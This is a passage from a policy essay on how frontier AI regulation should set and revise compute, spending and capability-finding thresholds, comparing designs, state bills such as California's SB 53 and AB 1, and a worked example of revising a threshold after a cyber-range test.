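They acknowledge that they have a weaker answer to dangerous models from smaller companies. At 2024 prices, a company could train four models using 10^26 operations each for about $280 million and remain exempt. The problem grows every year as methods improve. A spending threshold meant to identify the leading companies can go a long time without revision, but one meant to identify who can build something dangerous goes out of date about as quickly as a compute threshold.

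Bommasani and colleagues were wary of company-based thresholds for a similar reason, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential model. They also worried that such thresholds would cover large firms in other industries that were only experimenting with AI. Counting only AI research spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan do, mostly solves the second problem.

### Combining criteria

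A law that combines several measures covers more developers if it joins them with "or" than with "and". Suppose two tests each miss 20% of dangerous developers, and their misses are independent. A law that covers anyone who meets either test misses 4% of dangerous developers, while one that requires both misses 36%. Real tests aren't independent, because developers with more money tend to have both more compute and more revenue, so using "or" helps less than this example suggests.

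The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, has an unusually long list of thresholds, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending, more than $500 million a year in AI revenue, more than 500 AI staff, and training compute above 10^26 operations. A commission could adjust the compute threshold by regulation. Companies would find it harder to avoid coverage if meeting one threshold were enough, but a company near several would have to track them all.

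States could also end up with different definitions. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns of such a patchwork and describes a Michigan bill that uses yearly spending and spending per model instead of compute. New York has moved closer to California. According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models as well, but legislators dropped that in March 2026 in favour of California's wording. The change made compliance simpler, but it also let developers use distillation again as one of the easiest ways around a compute threshold.

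### Bringing in a model below the line

A regulator can leave the compute threshold where it is and also regulate individual models below it when tests show that they are dangerous. The EU allows this, but California doesn't. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's latest models fell outside California's law, SB 53, even though government testers at CAISI had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar American models. The finding therefore had no consequences for DeepSeek under that law. Poor safeguards aren't a capability of concern, but they make any such capability easier to misuse.

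This design responds fastest but gives developers the least advance notice, because nobody can test a model before it exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that if finding a dangerous capability brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look for one. Regulators can remove that incentive by making testing compulsory for a wider group of companies, chosen by compute or spending, so that avoiding the test is itself a violation. They should also publish the tests and pass marks in advance, except for details that would help attackers or let developers train for the test. A developer could then run the tests during training and anticipate the result.

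### The designs compared

The first three columns follow the criteria that Bommasani and colleagues recommend, and the ratings are rough.

| Design | Early knowledge | Simplicity | Outside verifiability | Resistance to evasion | Speed of revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute number, yearly review | High | High | Medium, with chip records | Low | Slow |
| Compute number set by agency rule | High, given notice | High | Medium | Low | Months |
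| Compute number indexed to efficiency | High, if the rate is fixed | Medium | Medium | Low | Automatic, perhaps at the wrong rate |
| Relative to the largest runs | Low | Medium | Low | Low | Automatic |
| Relative to the most capable models | Medium | Medium | High, with access | Medium | Automatic |
| Company research spending | High | High | Medium, through auditors | Medium | Slow, but seldom urgent |
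| Several criteria, any one sufficient | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Depends on the criteria |
| Capability finding | Low | Low | High, with access | Medium | Weeks |

All the designs that use only compute are easy to evade, because a company can make a strong model with little compute of its own by distilling or fine-tuning an existing one. Better rules for counting compute would help somewhat. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting (2025)* proposes seven principles to limit gaming, keep the count consistent between companies, and avoid discouraging safety work. For example, if safety testing counted towards the total, a company close to the threshold could stay below it by testing less.

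Outside verification matters even when nobody intends to cheat. Bommasani and colleagues note that few companies complied with an earlier AI rule in New York that let each company decide whether it was covered.

No design does well in every column. Combining a compute or spending threshold with capability findings comes closest, because developers know early whether they will meet the threshold, and the findings let the regulator act within weeks.

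### Should the number go up or down?

People who agree that a threshold is out of date often disagree about whether to raise or lower it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) described the 10^26 threshold as intended to rise over time, so that it would affect only a small number of frontier systems. Maldonado cites a projection from Epoch AI of about 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Anthropic's compute disclosure suggests that the projection may be too high, but if it is even roughly right, the threshold will cover many more models than intended. Raising it would exempt the companies that newly cross it.

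Lowering the threshold, as California's AB 1 would, brings in efficient models like most of this year's Claude releases, but also many unremarkable ones.

No single threshold number can keep serving both those who want to supervise the few leading developers and those who want to find every dangerous model. Maldonado wants CAISI to maintain a definition that is based on dangerous capabilities but covers relatively few models, which is possible only while those capabilities are rare. If fifty companies could build a model that breaks into hardened networks, the definition would have to cover all fifty models or leave out some dangerous ones.

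Setting separate thresholds for different duties would resolve much of this. A low compute threshold could trigger only a confidential notification and standard tests. Regulators would lower it as methods improve. A high threshold based on company spending could trigger the expensive duties, such as safety frameworks and yearly audits, and legislators could raise it as the industry grows. A model that failed a test would need safeguards against the danger that test measures, regardless of the developer's size.

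The tests needn't cost much where a computer can run them. A dozen runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on the UK institute's hardest cyber range would cost about $2,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of a 10^25-operation training run. Testing is harder in biology, where a laboratory trial takes months, so at the low threshold a regulator could reasonably ask only for written and automated tests.

SB 53 has two thresholds but doesn't separate the aims this way. Its revenue test applies only to developers that have already crossed 10^26 operations, so both thresholds limit the burden and neither covers dangerous models trained with less compute.

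False alarms would mainly hurt small companies. Brundage and colleagues note that start-ups that can't manage even a light audit might give up on a product. They mention letting technically knowledgeable regulators grant quick exemptions, which would suit a model that crosses the low threshold but obviously can't do anything dangerous, such as one that only generates music.

### A revision from start to finish

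An invented case shows how long a careful revision might take. A country requires cyber tests for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. During a routine check on smaller models, its AI safety institute tests one trained with 5 × 10^24. The model breaks into a hardened cyber range in 4 of 12 attempts, which no model below the threshold had done before. These successes show that the model has the capability, but its success rate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 65%.

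| Step | Who does it | Time | Finished by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the test with the same tools, attempts and token budget | A second institute | 3 weeks | |
| Issue a capability finding for this model | Regulator | 1 week | Month 1 |
| Test other models of similar size and propose a new number | Institute, outside experts, and developers in confidence | 2 months | Month 3 |
| Take public comments | Anyone | 1 month | Month 4 |
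| Decide and publish reasons | Regulator | 1 month | Month 5 |
| Give notice before the number applies | Regulator | 3 months | Month 8 |

These times are short but have precedents. The UK institute published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra 18 days after it finished testing. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) began the state's latest expert review on 18 September, and the Governor announced the review's recommendations exactly two months later. The Commerce Department allowed 30 days for comments on its 2024 proposal. In the EU, the three months that Parliament and the Council have to object could also serve as the notice period.

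The capability finding deals with the immediate danger. By the end of the first month, the developer has to restrict who can use the model for hacking, or take it offline until those restrictions are in place. If the developer had already released the weights, restrictions would come too late for that model, but the warning would still help defenders and the finding could cover the model's successor.

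Over the next two months, the institute tests a dozen other models trained with between 10^24 and 10^25 operations, and three of them also get in. The developers disclose in confidence that two of those three were distilled from much larger models, so the measure needs to change as well as the number. The regulator proposes that developers of a distilled model should count the compute of the model it learned from, and assume that figure is above the threshold if they can't find it out.

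The regulator also has to choose a number that will still make sense in month 8. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, over eight months it falls by a factor of:

10^(8/12) ≈ 4.6

Dividing 5 × 10^24 by 4.6 gives about 1.1 × 10^24, so the regulator proposes 10^24. A threshold meant to last a further year would have to be close to 10^23, which would cover a huge number of harmless models. It is better to accept that some dangerous models will fall below 10^24 during the year and to regulate those through capability findings. The institute therefore has to keep testing a sample of models below the threshold, or nobody will discover the next one that is unexpectedly dangerous.

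A developer planning a run has plenty of warning, because it can read the finding in month 1 and the proposal in month 3. If it starts training in month 6, the old number applies to that run, and the worst outcome is that a test shows its model is dangerous, which it would want to know anyway. Some companies would hurry to start before month 8, but the regulator could limit this by applying the new number to any run that lasts more than six months and to any major round of further training that begins after the change.

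Amending a statute would take much longer. If California's Legislature passes AB 1 in 2027 by the ordinary route, the new threshold will apply from January 2028, about 17 months after the Hugging Face hack. At the current pace, time horizons would grow more than 25-fold over those 17 months.

Even eight months is a long time in this domain. If a revision on this timetable had begun in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview first finished The Last Ones, the new threshold would have taken effect in December. By then, GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the much harder Zero Energy in every attempt.
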